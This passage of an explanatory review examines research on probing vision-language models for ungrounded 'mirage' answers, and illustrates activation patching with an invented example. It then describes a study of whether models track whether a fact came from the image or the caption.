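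Even a perfect version of this probe would predict errors, not a lack of grounding, so it should assign a low risk to ungrounded reports that are usually right.

### Mirage Probes

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to detect something closer to grounding. They tested whether a model's hidden states indicate that it was given an image but answered as it would have without one.

They ran each model twice on every question, once with the image and once without, and labelled the reply from the run with the image. They labelled it mirage-like if the two runs gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the reply without the image expressed uncertainty or said that the question couldn't be answered without an image. They discarded the remaining cases as ambiguous.

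The researchers acknowledge that the labels are a proxy for grounding. Model A's grounded answer about a yellow banana would count as mirage-like. A model that declines to answer without a film but gives every film the same report would count as non-mirage-like. The researchers also tried two other labelling schemes but rejected them because the probes were less accurate. Choosing labels this way favours those that are easy to predict, which aren't necessarily the ones that best identify ungrounded answers.

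To keep the probes from learning topics instead of mirages, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes a small change in wording changed the label. For example, the model might give the same reply to "Is there a pneumothorax?" with and without the film, but point out that the film is missing when asked "Does this film show a pneumothorax?" Each question whose label changed supplied one matched pair, with the same image and nearly the same wording but different labels.

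The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, on three benchmarks. The matched sets are small, with 164 replies from Ovis and 738 from Qwen. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on the models' hidden states, and a Naive Bayes classifier on only the text of the replies. Naive Bayes estimates how much more often each word or two-word phrase occurs under one label than the other, and combines these estimates into a prediction. The table gives accuracies for all three benchmarks together, after training on matched pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

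| Method | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on the text of the reply | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Linear probe, one layer | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Two-layer network, one layer | 72.8% | 60.4% |
| Linear probe, all layers joined together | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe, difference between the two runs | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The linear probe beat the text classifier by seven to nine points. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the probes detect more than surface patterns in the wording. The two-layer network did no better than the linear probe, which suggests that a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state captures most of the available signal.

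The matched pairs were essential to this. When the researchers trained on all labelled replies instead, Naive Bayes, using wording alone, reached 75.7% for Ovis and 72.8% for Qwen, and beat the linear probe of the main hidden states on every benchmark. A linear probe of Qwen's attention heads reached 81% on matched questions from VQA-RAD, but this was the best test result across every head and layer, and choosing it that way exaggerates the accuracy.

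Naive Bayes is also a weak baseline because it uses which words appear but not how they fit together. A language model given the same replies might close some of the gap. Contrary to the paper's claim, the linear probe doesn't always beat Naive Bayes on matched pairs. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, a probe of one type of layer output scored 63.3% and Naive Bayes scored 66.7%, though neither figure is very reliable because that set has only 18 matched replies.

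### Why the difference probe does so well

The probe in the last row of the table classifies the difference between the hidden states from runs with and without the image. On VQA-RAD, it reached 97.4% for Ovis and 96.0% for Qwen.

The labels come from the same two runs. A reply is labeled non-mirage-like exactly when the model hedged or declined without the image, and the difference probe receives states from that run. The paper doesn't explicitly specify which text the run without the image contained. If the states come from the model processing its own refusal, the probe only has to detect a refusal, and its high accuracy is close to circular. If the researchers kept the with-image reply and removed only the image, the overlap between labels and inputs is less direct, but the states could still reflect that the reply was unlikely without an image.

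The ordinary linear probe gives an idea of how much this matters, because it uses nothing from the run without the image. Adding that run raised accuracy by about 20 points for Ovis and 16 for Qwen. Some of this gain could reflect how the image changed the model's processing, as the researchers intended. A probe trained only on the run without the image would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. If that probe also reached 97% on VQA-RAD, comparing the runs would add nothing.

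Until someone does this test, the accuracies of 61 to 72% are better evidence of what can be read from the model's states when it has an image. The difference probe also has little practical use as a detector, because anyone who can run the model without the image can get the label directly by comparing the two replies.

### False images or learned answers

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. With a "textual bias", the model answers only from the wording of the question. With a "spurious image", the model builds a representation of an image that isn't there, such as one showing a collapsed lung, and answers from that. They argue that removing clues from a benchmark's text could prevent the first kind but not the second.

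Their evidence is a difference between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies as requiring the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers reason that mirages on VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images, while the other two benchmarks mix both kinds, which makes the probe less effective.

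They also introduce the Prior Harnessing Index, which measures how much the text of a question helps a model find the correct answer:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where reading the question made the correct answer less probable.

This is weak evidence for two mechanisms. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, including their topics and answer formats. Training separate probes on questions that did and didn't need the image should have helped if there were two mechanisms, but accuracy stayed at 58 to 61%. The index results are also mixed. If textual bias caused many of the mirages on MMMU-Pro, they should be more common where the text helps most, but the correlation on that benchmark was −0.23. It was positive only on MedXpertQA, at 0.14.

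The researchers also found no false image, reporting no detectable signal in the vision encoder or the projector. This was inevitable for the matched pairs, because both questions in a pair come with the same image and the encoder processes it without access to the question, so its output is identical. A false image would have to form later, inside the language model. The researchers describe their central result as correlational and the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis. They write that testing it would require intervening on the model's states.

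### Copying states between two runs

A probe can recover information from a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. For example, probes recovered the banana colours from models that answered incorrectly. To test whether a state affects the answer, researchers can change the state and see if the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another.

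Suppose we ask model A for the banana's colour in two photographs that are identical except that the banana is yellow in one and blue in the other. As before, the log-odds of "yellow" over "blue" are 6 for the yellow banana and −2 for the blue one, but model A is now a real network with 32 layers.

1. Run the model on the blue banana and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the yellow banana, but at a chosen layer, overwrite the states of chosen tokens with the saved ones.
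3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual and record the new log-odds.

The effect of the patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

effect = (6 − patched log-odds) / [6 − (−2)]

The results might look like this:

| States copied from the blue run | Log-odds of "yellow" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0% |
| All image tokens, before layer 1 | −2 | 100% |
| Image tokens that cover the banana, layer 10 | 0 | 75% |
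| Image tokens that cover a mug, layer 10 | 6 | 0% |
| Image tokens that cover the banana, layer 25 | 6 | 0% |
| Last token of the question, layer 10 | 6 | 0% |
| Last token of the question, layer 25 | −2 | 100% |

In this invented model, most of the colour information at layer 10 is in the tokens that cover the banana. By layer 25 it has reached the last token of the question, from which the model predicts its answer. The mug tokens are a control. If copying them had also changed the answer, the patch might just have been disrupting the model.

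For a word in the middle of a description, the researcher keeps the text before it the same in both runs. After "The banana is", for example, the log-odds of "yellow" versus "blue" measure the effect on that word. If the earlier text already says that the banana is yellow, the word may depend on that text, and patching the image tokens at this point could have no effect.

Attention blocking is a related method that stops one group of tokens from attending to another by setting that attention to zero, rather than copying states. For example, a researcher could block attention from the last token of the question to the banana's image tokens between layers 10 and 25. This removes information but doesn't replace it, so model A would still answer "yellow", as it does without an image.

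When a patch changes the answer from "yellow" to "blue", the copied states were enough to change it. Since the photographs differ only in the banana's colour, the answer also depends on that colour. A counterfactual edit to the image shows the same dependence without access to the weights. In a model like LLaVA, copying all the image tokens before the first layer is equivalent to showing the model the blue banana. Unlike a counterfactual edit, patching can also show the route that the information took through the model.

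A successful patch doesn't show that the answer is true, because a misreading of the image also depends on the model's internal states. Like an edit, a patch tests only one claim against one alternative. States other than the copied ones may also matter, and mixing states from two runs can put the model in a condition that no real photograph would produce.

A failed patch is harder to interpret. In the table, copying the banana's tokens at layer 25 has no effect, but only because the information has already moved to other tokens. Other image tokens may also contain the same information, since the encoder mixes information between image patches. For model B, even copying all the image tokens before the first layer would leave the answer "yellow", although the log-odds would fall.

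### Which input a fact came from

When a clinic sends a referral note along with an image, a finding in the model's report could have come from either one. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) studied whether models track which input information came from in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*.

They gave 11 open VLMs a photograph with a caption that described something else, and asked either what was in the image or what was in the caption. A model might receive a photograph of a surfer with the caption "a person riding a horse". They measured

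selectivity = share of replies from the requested source − share from the other source

A score of 1 means the model always used the right source, and 0 means it showed no preference. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many of the smaller models did much worse, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero.

The models could be using either of two cues. One is the formatting around the inputs: many VLMs put special marker tokens before and after an image, and the prompt introduced the caption with the word "Caption". The other is that image tokens themselves differ from text tokens. A linear probe could tell the two apart every time, even before the language model had processed them.

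To separate the cues, Hua and colleagues removed the markers or swapped them, so that the image carried the caption's label and vice versa. If a model relied only on markers, its selectivity should be about 0 after removal and −1 after a swap, while a model that relied only on content should show no change. In three of the best models, selectivity dropped in both cases but stayed above zero.

The drop came almost entirely from questions about the caption, where the models did little better than chance. They still reported the image correctly. Hua and colleagues suggest that image tokens are recognisable as an image without any label, while a caption is one piece of text among others. In keeping with this, removing or swapping the markers had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL-32B when the question used the word "text", but a large effect when it used "caption" or "document".

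The researchers used a form of patching to investigate what the markers do. They ran a model with the markers in place, saved the states of the image and caption tokens, and copied those states into a run without markers. If this restores the model's performance, the markers must already have added information to those tokens about which input they belong to. The researchers conclude that the markers do help in this way, making that information more robust.

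They also tried steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states during a run. They trained the vectors but left the model's weights unchanged. By altering the states of markers and content, they could reverse which source the model treated as the image. The model's use of sources therefore depends on states that researchers can locate and change. But because the vectors were trained to produce this effect, they show what can control the model, which may not be what normally controls it.

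The results on images are somewhat reassuring for clinical use. When asked what the film shows, a strong model can usually distinguish the film from the note, at least when the two describe completely different things. A real note usually agrees with the film on most points, which makes the source of any one finding harder to establish. In addition, selectivity counts only replies that match the image or the caption, so it can't detect a pneumothorax that appears in neither and that the model added from its language prior.
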